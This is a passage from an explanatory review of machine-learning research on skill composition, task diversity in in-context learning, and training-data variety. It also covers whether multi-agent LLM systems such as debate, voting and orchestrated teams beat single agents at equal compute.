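OpenAI's GPT-4 earned full marks on 94 per cent of pairs, 52 per cent of sets of four and 29 per cent of sets of six. GPT-3.5 dropped from 53 per cent on pairs to 8 per cent on sets of four, and Meta's LLaMA-2-70B from 28 per cent to zero. Each model had three attempts at every combination, and only the best mark counted (pass@3).

To find out whether GPT-4 had seen the combinations before, Yu and colleagues removed the 17 most common skills and gave no credit for a skill that the text mentioned by name. GPT-4 then succeeded on 12 per cent of sets of five and 8 per cent of sets of six. They estimated that an average skill appears in at most 1.44 per cent of sentences and an average topic in at most 0.22 per cent. If skills and topics occur independently, the share of combinations that 50 billion sentences could contain is at most

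0.0144ᵏ × 0.0022 × 50,000,000,000,

which is about 7 per cent for five skills and 0.1 per cent for six. Even if GPT-4 succeeded on every five-skill combination in the data, at least 5 of its 12 percentage points came from new ones.

The independence assumption is shaky because the researchers checked it only for pairs. They also used RedPajama as a stand-in for GPT-4's training data, which OpenAI has not published. In *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?*, Zhao, Kaur and colleagues (2024) cite an estimate of 11 per cent for five skills if the data contains 2 trillion tokens, only one percentage point below GPT-4's 12 per cent. The margin for six skills is much larger. The marks also depend heavily on which model does the marking. GPT-4 gave LLaMA-2-70B full marks on 2 per cent of triples, while LLaMA-2-70B gave itself full marks on 47 per cent, although on a smaller sample.

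Zhao and colleagues then asked whether small models could learn to combine skills from examples. GPT-4 wrote texts that showed one, two or three skills, and the researchers kept the 13,957 that earned full marks. The texts with more than one skill combined only literary and rhetorical skills. The main test asked the models to combine other kinds of skill, such as logic, physical common sense and reasoning about what people believe, which they had seen in training only one at a time. The table gives the percentage of these new combinations that earned full marks.

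| Skills per training text | LLaMA-2-13B: 3 skills | 4 skills | 5 skills | Mistral-7B: 3 skills | 4 skills | 5 skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 4 | 1 | 0 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| One | 5 | 1 | 0 | 20 | 5 | 4 |
| One or two | 25 | 5 | 2 | 37 | 17 | 10 |
| One to three | 37 | 9 | 2 | 49 | 26 | 13 |

Practice with single skills accounts for little of LLaMA's gain and a modest part of Mistral's. Most of the gain came from training on texts that combined skills, and it carried over to unfamiliar skills and larger combinations. The amount of data does not explain the gain. On a test that used all the skills, LLaMA succeeded on 11 per cent of sets of four skills after training on 8,000 texts, some combining three skills, but on only 1 per cent after training on about 10,000 texts with at most two skills each. When Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus graded the results instead of GPT-4, scores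 rose but the pattern stayed the same.

LLaMA combined five skills in only 2 per cent of attempts, and Zhao and colleagues could not afford to repeat the training runs. The small models went beyond the examples they were trained on, but this isn't transcendence, because GPT-4, which wrote all the examples, could already combine five skills.

These scores come from 2023 and 2024 models, so they don't show what current models can do. Yu and colleagues expected stronger models to outgrow their version of the test, and suggested adding more skills per text, more specialised skills and secret lists. Researchers have also begun to study why models fail to combine skills. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) concludes that a model must recognise that a task is a combination and match each basic skill to the right step. A model that misses this structure has too many separate tasks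 to learn, since ten possible operations at each of five steps make 100,000 combinations.

### How many tasks before a model learns the general method?

Nobody can be sure what was in a commercial model's pre-training data. Some researchers therefore train small models from scratch on artificial tasks, where they can change the number of tasks and keep everything else fixed. They mostly study in-context learning, in which a model works out a task from examples in its prompt without changing its parameters.

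*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known experiment. Each task was defined by a hidden list of eight numbers, **w**. The prompt contained up to 16 examples, each with an input **x** of eight numbers and an output *y* = **w**·**x** plus noise. The model had to predict the output for the next input. It was trained on tasks from a fixed pool and tested on new ones.

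A model can either memorise the pool and give most weight to the tasks that best fit the examples, or calculate **w** from the examples alone, which statisticians do with ridge regression. Suppose **w** is a single number and the pool contains only 1 and 3. The prompt comes from a new task with *w* = 5 and gives the examples *x* = 1, *y* = 5 and *x* = 2, *y* = 10. A model that has memorised the pool estimates 3, the closest value in the pool, however many examples it gets. Ridge regression, with the noise level used in the experiment, gives (1×5 + 2×10) / (1² + 2² + 0.25) = 4.76, and its estimate gets closer to 5 with more examples.

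With up to 64 tasks in the pool, the model behaved like the memoriser. With more, it gradually came closer to ridge regression. Raventós and colleagues found a threshold when they added training examples without adding tasks. With up to about 16,000 tasks, extra examples made the model more like the memoriser and worse at new tasks, but from about 33,000 tasks, they made it more like ridge regression and better at new tasks. This is surprising because memorising gives a lower loss on the training tasks however many there are. Above the threshold, the model could solve new tasks because it did worse on its training objective than it could have.

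The threshold depends on the model as well as the data. For a smaller network, it was between 2,000 and 4,000 tasks. When the hidden list grew from 8 to 16 and then to 32 numbers, the threshold only doubled each time, although the space of possible tasks grew exponentially.

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) explains the switch as a trade-off between accuracy and complexity. The memoriser fits the training tasks better, but it has to store every one, so it becomes more complex as the pool grows. The general method stays the same size. If training favours simple solutions, the model will switch to the general method once the pool is large enough. Abreu and colleagues explained composition in much the same way, but Wurgaft and colleagues turned the idea into a formula with three adjustable numbers and used it to predict the outputs of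 trained models on three kinds of task. The predictions matched almost perfectly, including under conditions they had not used to set those numbers.

Their account also implies that the general method may not last. Memorising fits the training data better, and this advantage counts for more with longer training. At intermediate pool sizes, models did learn the general method first and then drop it. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) describes a similar rise and fall on a different task. Raventós and colleagues, however, saw no change in the threshold of their smaller network when they trained it four times as long. Both results could be right, because Wurgaft and colleagues found that the time before memorising takes over grows faster than linearly with the number of tasks. For a large pool, the switch may therefore take longer than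 any practical training run. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) hypothesises instead that above some critical level of variety, a model never switches to memorising.

Mathematical models support the basic finding. In *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, Lu, Letey and colleagues (2024) derived a sharp transition between memorising and generalising in a simplified, exactly solvable network. In another such network, described in *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026), training loss fell steadily regardless of the number of training tasks, but loss on new tasks rose during training with 10 tasks and fell with 100.

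How much training tasks differ matters, as well as how many there are. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) treated each task as a point on a ten-dimensional sphere and trained models only on tasks within a certain angle of one pole. When that angle was below about 120 degrees, models did better on new tasks from the training region than on tasks outside it, but above 120 degrees they did equally well on both. A 120-degree region already covers about 94 per cent of the sphere's area, though the rest holds the tasks least like those in training. The researchers also varied the spread and number of tasks together across 480 models, and found that some models had trained on enough tasks to handle new ones from the same region but on too narrow a range to handle any others.

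More varied training data had drawbacks in several of these experiments. When given only a few examples, Goddard and colleagues' models that were trained on a narrow region of tasks beat the standard general method within that region, because their training had already narrowed the range of likely answers. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) varied the number of training tasks from 24 to 192 while keeping the total at 1.2 million prompts. For one of the two kinds of learner it compared, more tasks improved performance on unseen tasks but reduced it on the training tasks. The other kind improved on unseen tasks with little loss on the training tasks.

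### Variety in real training data

Raventós and colleagues point out that it is unclear how to divide a large collection of text into tasks, let alone count them. Studies of real language models therefore depend on the imperfect measures above. They also have to separate the effect of variety from the effects of the data's quality and its similarity to the test.

*Beyond Scale* (2023) reports pre-training 44 models of up to 7 billion parameters from scratch. It measures the variety of training data by the average distance between embeddings of batches of text. Models trained on more varied data were better at predicting text from a range of other collections. But more varied data is also more likely to include text similar to those collections, and that similarity could explain part of the gain.

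Quality is hard to separate from variety too. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) compared six ways of selecting 40 per cent of a body of text, using seven measures of variety. A classifier designed to pick out high-quality pages chose more varied text than random selection did on all seven measures, with a Vendi score of 179 compared with 168. If a model trained on those pages improves, either their quality or their variety could be responsible. The same method ranked first for variety on every measure, but second place differed between measures. The method with the second-highest Vendi score came fourth by average distance.

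Fine-tuning takes less computation than pretraining, so researchers can train many models on datasets of equal size. In *Measuring Data Diversity for Instruction Tuning*, Yang, Nan and colleagues (2025) made 53 selections of 10,000 examples from the same three collections of instructions and conversations, and fine-tuned LLaMA-3-8B on each. They did not filter for quality, to avoid favouring some selections over others. GPT-4 judged the models' answers. Variety of vocabulary hardly predicted the results. Measures based on distance overrated datasets full of outliers and underrated those that covered common subjects well, while measures of coverage did roughly the opposite.

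Yang and colleagues proposed a new measure, NovelSum, that gives more weight to the differences between close neighbours. It also increases distances in crowded areas such as mathematics and code, where texts that look alike can still teach a model different things. Its correlation with performance was 0.97. That figure probably overstates how well the measure works, because they designed it after studying where other measures had failed on the same datasets, and some of those datasets contained obvious duplicates. NovelSum also did well when they repeated the experiment with a different model, Qwen-2.5-7B. However, the best method of selecting data differed between the two models, so the most useful variety seems to depend partly on the model being trained.

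*Prismatic Synthesis* (Jung, Han and colleagues, 2025) measures the variety of training data by how differently the examples change a model. Each example pushes the model's parameters in some direction, given by its gradient. If two examples push in similar directions, training on one also lowers the loss on the other, so the second adds little. Jung and colleagues computed the gradients with a small model and used the gradients' Vendi score as the measure of variety. They fine-tuned models on about 300 datasets drawn from two pools of machine-written problems, one in mathematics and one in judging whether one statement follows from another.

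With 100,000 examples per dataset, the rank correlation between this score and accuracy on unfamiliar mathematics tests was 0.90, compared with 0.75 for the Vendi score of ordinary embeddings. A varied set of 10,000 examples often beat a less varied set of 100,000. These comparisons control for the number of examples but not the number of tokens, so longer solutions could explain some of the differences between datasets of the same size.

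Jung and colleagues also tested the effects of varied reasoning and varied topics separately. They had a model write one dataset from 10,000 seed problems and 100 fictional characters, and another from 100 seed problems and 10,000 characters. At 10,000 examples each, the model trained on the first dataset scored 54.8 on unfamiliar tests and the model trained on the second scored 38.2. The embedding score wrongly ranked the second dataset higher, at 24.5 against 22.0. Adding characters to the prompt is a common way to make generated data more varied, but in a separate test the benefit levelled off early as the dataset grew.

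Two studies from 2026 also favour variety that is relevant to the task. *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.97 between variety and accuracy on school mathematics problems. Resemblance to the reference data had no statistically significant effect, but with only seven datasets the study could easily have missed a moderate one. *Less is Enough* (2026) tested the detection of toxic text. Greater variety of words went with lower performance (a correlation of −0.58), and the overall spread of embeddings was a poor predictor of performance. Performance correlated strongly (0.93) with how many task-relevant features the data covered, where a feature is a pattern in a model's internal activity. Adding variety at random can reduce the share of examples that are useful for the task.

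Variety mattered less when the test resembled the training data. Jung and colleagues found that dataset size had a larger effect than variety on scores for the two collections of mathematics problems that had supplied their seeds. Very low variety still hurt scores, but above a modest level, more variety didn't reliably raise them.

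## Do groups of models beat one model with the same compute?

Varied training data changes what a single model learns. Developers can also have several trained models work on the same problem. Such a group usually uses more compute than one model answering once, so a higher score alone doesn't show that cooperation helped.

### Four ways to combine models

The simplest way to combine several agents' answers is to have each agent answer separately and take a majority vote. Yilun Du and colleagues proposed debate in 2023 to make language models reason better and get more facts right. Debate also begins with separate answers. In each later round, every agent gets the question again along with other agents' latest answers, and writes a revised answer. After the last round, a program usually takes a majority vote. Designers also choose which agents see which others' answers. *Debate or Vote* (Choi,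 Zhu and Li, 2025) represents a debate as a network, with a line between two agents if they see each other's answers.

Mixture-of-agents replaces the final vote with an aggregator model. In the two-layer version, several agents answer separately, then the aggregator generates a final answer from all of theirs. Unlike a vote, the aggregator can reject the most common answer or combine correct parts of different solutions.

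An orchestrator reads the task, splits it into parts and assigns each part to a worker agent. It then checks the workers' reports, assigns more work if necessary and writes the final answer. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from financial research, in which one worker reads regulatory news about a merger, another reads company filings and a third assesses the effect on operations.

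### The missing baseline

Early multi-agent systems seemed to do very well. Kim and colleagues cite a score of 89 per cent for five agents on HumanEval, a test of short programming problems. But Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) points out in *PACE* that researchers often compared a new debate method only with one model answering once. The same preprint cites *More Agents Is All You Need* (2024), which found that accuracy rises with the number of agents even if they only vote, without communicating. Researchers therefore have to compare debate with a vote to show that debate helps.

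Choi and colleagues compared single runs, debate and majority voting across 14 pairs of models and benchmarks. On average, a single run got 67.0 per cent of questions right, a two-round debate among five agents got 71.5 per cent, and a majority vote among five samples got 74.7 per cent, about 3 percentage points more than the debate. The five samples were the answers the agents gave before they read one another's work, so the vote also used less compute than the debate.

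How much less compute a vote uses depends on how much the agents read. Suppose *K* agents take part in *T* rounds, and *r* is the answer's share of the tokens in a single sample, with the prompt making up the rest. If agents read only the other agents' answers from the previous round, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi calculates that the debate uses as many tokens as

*k* = *KT* + (*T* − 1)*K*(*K* − 1)*r*

independent samples. Five agents over two rounds write ten answers, which accounts for the first term. In the second round, each of the five also reads four answers, or 20 in total. If the answer is half of each sample, reading those 20 takes as many tokens as ten more samples, so the debate costs as much as 20 single answers. A third round raises this to 35, or to 52.5 if the agents reread the messages from every earlier round. The formula counts tokens read and tokens written equally. Providers usually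 charge less for reading, so the difference in money is smaller.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also reviewed the results of nine published studies, including the one by Choi and colleagues, covering 516 multi-agent configurations. Some comparisons reported two baselines: a single greedy run, in which the model always picks the most likely next token, and several samples from the model. Groups beat the greedy run in 123 of these comparisons, but in 53 of the 123 they had no lead over several samples. Against baselines with several samples or a matched budget, groups scored 4.2 percentage points lower on average and did not beat the baseline in 74 per cent of comparisons. The average deficit was only 1.2 points in comparisons that matched a specific resource.

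We can't infer from these averages how often groups help in general. Six of the nine studies were designed to examine multi-agent systems sceptically, one study supplied 180 of the 516 configurations, and Sajjadi Mohammadabadi chose the first five studies without a search protocol. The claim that groups did worse on average in all eight studies with such baselines also depends on counting a team whose members work in sequence as a group. The preprint's own definitions classify that team as a single agent, and counting it that way makes the average in one of the eight studies slightly positive.

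### How a debate can lose correct answers

An agent that reads other answers can correct a mistake, but it can also abandon a correct answer. Let *p* be the average accuracy of the agents before a round of debate. If the round corrects a share *a* of the wrong agents and misleads a share *b* of the right ones, accuracy changes by

(1 − *p*)*a* − *pb*.

A round lowers accuracy whenever *p* is greater than *a*/(*a* + *b*). Suppose a round corrects 30 per cent of wrong agents and misleads 10 per cent of right ones, so the threshold is 0.3/0.4, or 75 per cent. A group that starts at 60 per cent accuracy gains 12 points and loses 6, so it rises to 66 per cent. A group that starts at 80 per cent gains 6 and loses 8, so it falls to 78 per cent, even though a wrong agent is three times as likely to change its answer as a right one. If the rates stay the same, further rounds bring both groups closer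 to 75 per cent.

The formula describes the average agent, but the group's answer comes from a vote. If five agents are each right 60 per cent of the time and make independent errors, a majority vote before the debate is right 68 per cent of the time. After one round, the average agent is right 66 per cent of the time. If their errors were still independent, the vote would now be right 78 per cent of the time. But if the debate has made them all agree, the vote is only as accurate as one agent. The debate has then lowered the group's accuracy from 68 to 66 per cent, even though it raised the average agent's from 60 to 66 per cent.

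In practice, debate does seem to lead models to agree on wrong answers. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi ran a three-round debate among five copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, on 250 questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test. All five agents ended with the same wrong answer on 16.4 per cent of questions, compared with 2.4 per cent for five independent samples. The debate got 56.7 per cent of questions right with 19,571 tokens per question, while a vote among 16 samples got 58.1 per cent right with 13,982. This difference is well within the margin of error, and debate could still be up to about 3.5 points more accurate than the vote. Mixture-of-agents did clearly worse, scoring 7.2 points below a vote with the same number of tokens.

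The same experiment included a placebo debate, in which every message an agent received came from a different question. Accuracy was 55.0 per cent, only about four fewer correct answers than in the real debate. For this model, reading relevant arguments was hardly better than reading irrelevant ones. A stronger model might make better use of relevant arguments. But Choi and colleagues have a theoretical reason to expect little from debate. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) summarises their proof that, under certain conditions, an agent's expected belief in the right answer doesn't change during a debate, so individual agents change their minds but don't move systematically towards the truth.

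### Can messages add anything?

A more general argument against groups comes from information theory. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, let *Y* be the correct answer, *C* everything a single agent can read, and *M* the messages that a group produces from *C*. The mutual information *I*(*Y*; *C*) measures how much knowing *C* reduces uncertainty about *Y*. A theorem called the data processing inequality states that processing data cannot add information about something outside it, so

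*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*).

This also follows without the theorem, because an ideal agent that has *C* could produce the messages itself and then answer exactly as the group would. Its best possible accuracy is therefore at least as high as that of any agent that sees only the messages.

This argument assumes ideal agents, but real models have limited computation. Suppose a model has to find the prime factors of 8,051. The number determines the answer, 83 and 97, so a message suggesting 83 adds no information in this sense, but it would save the model most of the work. The argument would also imply that a model can't benefit from writing out its reasoning, which contains nothing beyond the question and what the model already knows. Yet writing down the intermediate step greatly helped Abreu and colleagues' model answer two-hop questions. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi accepts this point. Communication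 adds no information when every agent receives the same prompt, but only experiments can show whether debate beats a vote with the same number of tokens. The argument also doesn't apply to agents that start with different information or use tools to collect more.

Tran and Kiela tested this with questions from the FRAMES and MuSiQue datasets, which require combining several facts. They gave a single agent and five kinds of team the same limit on thinking tokens, which are the tokens a model writes while reasoning. The limit didn't count the prompt or the final answer. In the sequential team, a planner splits the question into steps, workers take one step each and pass on their results, and an aggregator writes the answer. In the parallel-roles team, two agents try to answer while a third collects facts and a fourth looks for pitfalls. In the ensemble, a judge chooses among independent answers.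 The table gives average accuracy, in per cent, across four models and both datasets.

| Thinking-token limit | Single agent | Sequential team | Parallel roles | Debate | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 36.3 | 37.0 | 28.0 |
| 500 | 39.0 | 37.6 | 36.5 | 38.0 | 31.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 37.9 | 38.1 | 38.8 | 33.3 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 38.7 | 42.3 | 42.0 | 42.0 |

With a limit of 100 tokens, most of the teams do better than the single agent, but Tran and Kiela discount this because none of the systems can reason usefully with so few tokens. The single agent leads most clearly at 1,000 tokens. By 10,000 tokens its lead has almost gone, except over the sequential team, because it stops improving after about 1,000 tokens while the other teams catch up. These results support the claim that teams do no better than a single agent more strongly than the claim that they do worse.

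If anything, the comparison favoured the teams, because it didn't count the tokens they used to read one another's messages. Google's Gemini models also stopped reasoning well before the limit when they worked alone. At a limit of 1,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Flash showed about half as much reasoning alone as it did in a sequential team. Debate's best case was Gemini 2.5 Pro on MuSiQue at a limit of 5,000 tokens, where it scored 47.0 per cent against the single agent's 41.9. When the researchers prompted the single agent to consider possible interpretations before answering, it scored 45.5 per cent, so longer reasoning may explain most of debate's lead.

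The single agent and the team also solved somewhat different questions. With Gemini 2.5 Flash on 1,175 MuSiQue questions, the single agent correctly answered 124 that the sequential team missed, and the team correctly answered 72 that the single agent missed. The team considered about twice as many people, places and other entities. This sometimes led it to an answer the single agent missed, but more often led it away from the question.

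The sequential team had an advantage when the single agent couldn't use its context properly. Tran and Kiela tested this with Alibaba's Qwen3-30B and a limit of 1,000 thinking tokens, replacing a growing share of the input tokens with random ones. The single agent did better when they replaced 30 per cent, but the team did clearly better when they replaced 70 per cent. Adding irrelevant sentences did not put the team ahead. Dividing up the work therefore seems to help when the input is badly corrupted, but not when it is merely longer.

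### When the work can be divided

Questions with short answers may be a poor test of teamwork, so Kim and colleagues studied tasks in which agents use tools and respond to the results, such as browsing the web or fixing software. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, for 260 configurations. In independent teams, agents don't communicate and a final step joins their outputs. Centralised teams have an orchestrator, decentralised teams debate, and hybrid teams combine the two. The table gives the single agent's average success rate and the change relative to it for the best and worst kinds of team.

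| Benchmark | Task | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding information on websites | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
| WorkBench | Office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
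| PlanCraft | Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

In financial analysis, the centralised team raised the success rate from 34.9 to 63.1 per cent. Workers could investigate filings, news and operations separately, whereas a single agent covered them in turn and less fully. Crafting in Minecraft has to be done in sequence. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed six blocks and crafted the wall. In a centralised team, one agent researched the recipe, another checked the inventory, which every agent could already see, and only the third did any crafting. Because the budget was fixed, the messages between agents left less of it for the task.

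Kim and colleagues gave teams and single agents the same prompts and tools, and matched the maximum number of steps and the average number of reasoning tokens, but total compute was not necessarily equal. Across all tasks, centralised teams succeeded about as often as single agents (46.3 against 46.6 per cent) but had less than a third as much success per token. They must therefore have used about three times as many tokens, and some of their improvement in financial analysis could have come from the extra tokens. The study used only 20 tasks each from SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, the last two benchmarks added, so small differences on them mean little.

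The best-known result of the study is that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45 per cent of the time. The figure comes from a formula fitted to all 260 configurations. Its two main terms for the number of agents add up to

(0.040 − 0.236*P*)*N*,

where *N* is a measure of the number of agents and *P* is the single agent's success rate, in standard deviations above the average. The sum changes sign at *P* = 0.040/0.236 = 0.17, which corresponds to a success rate of about 45 per cent.

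This threshold is very uncertain. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the first coefficient runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so it could easily be zero or negative. The second coefficient is no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounts for correlation between results on the same benchmark. The threshold also fits the averages in the table only loosely. The best team improved on office tasks, which are well above 45 per cent, but gained almost nothing on command-line tasks, which are well below it. On configurations left out of the fitting, the full formula explained 37 per cent of the variation in performance (R² = 0.373), while a simpler formula without any measures of coordination explained 36 per cent. The full formula was better at ranking architectures than at predicting performance, and picked the best of the five for 87 per cent of those configurations.

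Kim and colleagues also report that errors were amplified 17.2 times in independent teams but only 4.4 times in centralised ones, where the orchestrator checks the workers' output. This factor is an estimate, based on records of each run, of the extra work caused by coordination failures, not a ratio of wrong answers. Independent teams failed on 63 per cent of tasks and single agents on 53 per cent, which is only 1.2 times as often. The result isn't evidence against voting either, because the independent teams' outputs were combined without a vote or any comparison.

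Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, tested the 45 per cent rule in simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a phone company. In their team, an orchestrator talked to the customer, a second agent used the database and a third advised on company policy. The team did worse than a single agent in 12 of the 13 valid combinations of model and company, and tied in the other. In the two combinations where the rule predicted an advantage for the team, it scored 13 and 22 percentage points lower. Without a limit on tokens, the team at best matched the single agent, while using 5.5 times as many tokens. However, a better-designed team might have done better, because the orchestrator had to plan without seeing descriptions of the database tools, and the database agent carried out only about a quarter of the requested changes exactly as written.

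*The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found that automatically designed teams consistently did worse than a vote among samples from one model, while costing up to ten times as much. *At Equal Inference Cost* (Dylan, Brennan and colleagues, 2026) kept the team's design fixed and used an automatic search to improve the agents' instructions. The search was allowed the same number of model calls for a single agent as for a team of planner, executor and critic. On 134 simulated household tasks, the team succeeded 76.9 per cent of the time and the single agent 75.4 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. After the search, the team needed 1.8 times as many calls per task as the single agent. All the agents were copies of one small model, and the planner's and critic's instructions ended up empty.

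Teams designed by experts did better in the study by Jwalapuram and colleagues. Anchan and Sen cite one such team that raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-5 from 57.0 to 96.5 on a task with a large amount of context. This gain is among the largest in this literature, but Sajjadi Mohammadabadi classifies the result as a comparison with unmatched tools, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from dividing the work.

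### Searching in parallel and working in fresh contexts

Companies that build multi-agent systems mostly use them for larger jobs than answering test questions. Yang and Shi cite Anthropic's 2025 description of its research system as an example of large gains from using several agents, which together used many times the tokens of a single agent. Kim and colleagues put the increase at 15 times, and Tran and Kiela read Anthropic as saying that extra compute explains much of the advantage. Such a gain doesn't show that several agents beat one with the same compute. It may still be worth paying for, since agents that search in parallel can finish sooner than one that runs its searches in turn, and a token count doesn't measure the time saved.

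A better argument for groups is that some tasks are too long for one agent to do reliably. Models tend to make more mistakes as their context fills up. Anchan and Sen describe a trade-off between an "attention tax" (errors caused by a long context) and a "handoff tax" (information lost when one agent summarises its work for the next). Their example is an agent that checks a ledger, one transaction per step. With figures they chose as plausible, the agent's chance of failing on a transaction is about 1 per cent at the start, 5 per cent by the 22nd transaction and 19 per cent by the 100th. Each handoff to a fresh agent carries a 2 per cent risk of failure.

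Suppose a new agent takes over after every five transactions, with the same thinking budget per transaction as a single agent doing all the work. On these figures, the single agent completes ten transactions without an error 84 per cent of the time, and the series of agents does so 85 per cent of the time. Over 100 transactions, the series succeeds 16 per cent of the time, and the single agent succeeds about once in 49,000 attempts.

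Anchan and Sen then measured both taxes for gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on a real version of the task. They predicted that a divided system would start to beat a single agent at about ten steps. It did win at 20, 50 and 100 steps, with success rates within 9 percentage points of the prediction. They tested only one model on one task, and nothing shorter than 20 steps, where the systems should have been close. But the result is evidence of an advantage that comes from starting again with a short context rather than from a larger thinking budget. Getting this advantage may not require a second agent. Anchan and Sen describe a method that removes finished parts of the work from a single agent's context, which they call "decomposition without a second agent".

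Meyerson and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, tested an extreme version of this idea on the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, a stack of discs must be moved between three pegs, one disc at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. With *n* discs the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 1,048,575 for 20 discs. They used separate agents for every move. *LEAD* (2026) describes this kind of set-up as one where an agent sees only the current position and writes the next move and the resulting position, so old mistakes can't build up in its context. For each move, Meyerson and colleagues collected answers, discarding any that showed signs of an error, until one was ahead of the others by a set number of votes.

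This kind of vote is very effective if errors are independent. If each answer is right 99 per cent of the time and the wrong answers are all the same, the chance that the wrong answer is the first to lead by *k* votes is 1/(1 + 99ᵏ). With *k* = 3, that is about one in a million, which gives a 34 per cent chance of getting all 1,048,575 moves right. With *k* = 4, it is about one in 96 million, and the chance of a perfect solution rises to 99 per cent, with an average of slightly more than four answers per move. The real system completed the puzzle without an error.

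A single agent with the same 99 per cent accuracy per move would have about a 1 in 10⁴⁵⁷⁷ chance of solving the whole puzzle. No feasible number of complete attempts would produce a correct solution, and voting among them would not help. The divided system therefore passes the pass@*k* test, the strictest of the four comparisons, for any feasible *k*.

A single agent would nearly always get each move right, and the gain came from catching the rare mistakes before they could affect the next move, much as the chess model gained by avoiding its sources' blunders. This doesn't show that the agents together have a skill that each of them lacks. One model that took a vote among its own answers at each move and then cleared its context would be the same system. Meyerson and colleagues also decided in advance how to divide the puzzle, which is easy for the Towers of Hanoi because every step has the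 same form. Most long tasks don't come with such a division, and an agent that has to find one can get it wrong, as the orchestrators did in Minecraft.

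## Does it help if the agents differ?

Many of the groups in these comparisons were copies of one model, and copies tend to make the same mistakes. Designers try to address this by making the agents differ in one of four ways. They can give each agent a different role in its prompt, such as lawyer or engineer, different procedures or tools, different weights (parameters), or different information. A role name adds a few words to the prompt without changing what the model knows, whereas dividing up information can create questions that the agents could answer only together.

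### What shared errors cost a group

Suppose *K* agents each estimate a number. Their errors average zero and have the same variance σ², and the errors of any two agents have correlation ρ. The variance of the sum contains σ² once for each agent and ρσ² once for each of the *K*(*K* − 1) ordered pairs of agents. Dividing by *K*² gives the variance of their average:

σ² × [1/*K* + (*K* − 1)ρ/*K*].

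With ten agents and a correlation of 0.6, the term in brackets is 0.1 + 0.54 = 0.64, so the ten agents are only as precise as about 1.6 independent ones (1/0.64). Adding more agents hardly helps, because the term never falls below ρ. The table gives the equivalent number of independent agents.

| Agents in the group | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.6 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
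| 10 | 10 | 2.7 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 100 | 3.3 | 1.7 | 1.1 |

If the correlation between agents' errors is 0.6, halving it lowers the variance of a ten-agent average more than adding 90 agents does. The formula applies to averages of numbers and is only a rough guide to votes on multiple-choice questions. It also leaves out bias, the error that agents share on average, which averaging does not reduce.

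### Different models, similar mistakes

Language models' errors are correlated, even though models from different companies have different weights and at least partly different training data. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using two public leaderboards with 71 and 349 models. For each pair of models, they counted how often the wrong answers matched on multiple-choice questions that both models got wrong. On the smaller leaderboard, the answers matched 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if models picked a wrong option at random. On the larger one, where most questions have ten options, they matched 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent by chance.

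Models from the same company matched more often, but on the smaller leaderboard accuracy mattered more. The regression there implies that sharing a company raises the match rate by about 2 percentage points, and that two models from different companies match about 74 per cent of the time if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average. A designer who picks the best model from each company will therefore tend to pick models whose mistakes overlap.

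These percentages are not values of ρ, and a match doesn't always mean the models share a flaw. If the answer key is wrong, two models that both give the true answer count as sharing a mistake, and strong models would do this most often. A third dataset gives a closer estimate of ρ. When 20 models rated how well CVs fitted job descriptions, the correlation between their errors was about 0.65 for models of average accuracy from different companies. At that correlation, ten models are worth about 1.5 independent ones. This is probably too pessimistic, because the researchers measured every model's error against the same human rating, so a human mistake looks like an error shared by all the models.

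Shared errors also weaken groups in which one model judges another. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that judges overrated models weaker than themselves, because a judge accepts a wrong answer that it would have given itself.

More recent models show the same tendency. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right 84.3 per cent of the time, while the best model alone was right 90.5 per cent. The paper attributes this to shared errors, though weak models can also outvote a strong one when their errors are unrelated. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions. This is weak evidence for the paper's claim that the group "knows" the answer, because 15 random guesses among four options would include the right one 98.7 per cent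 of the time.

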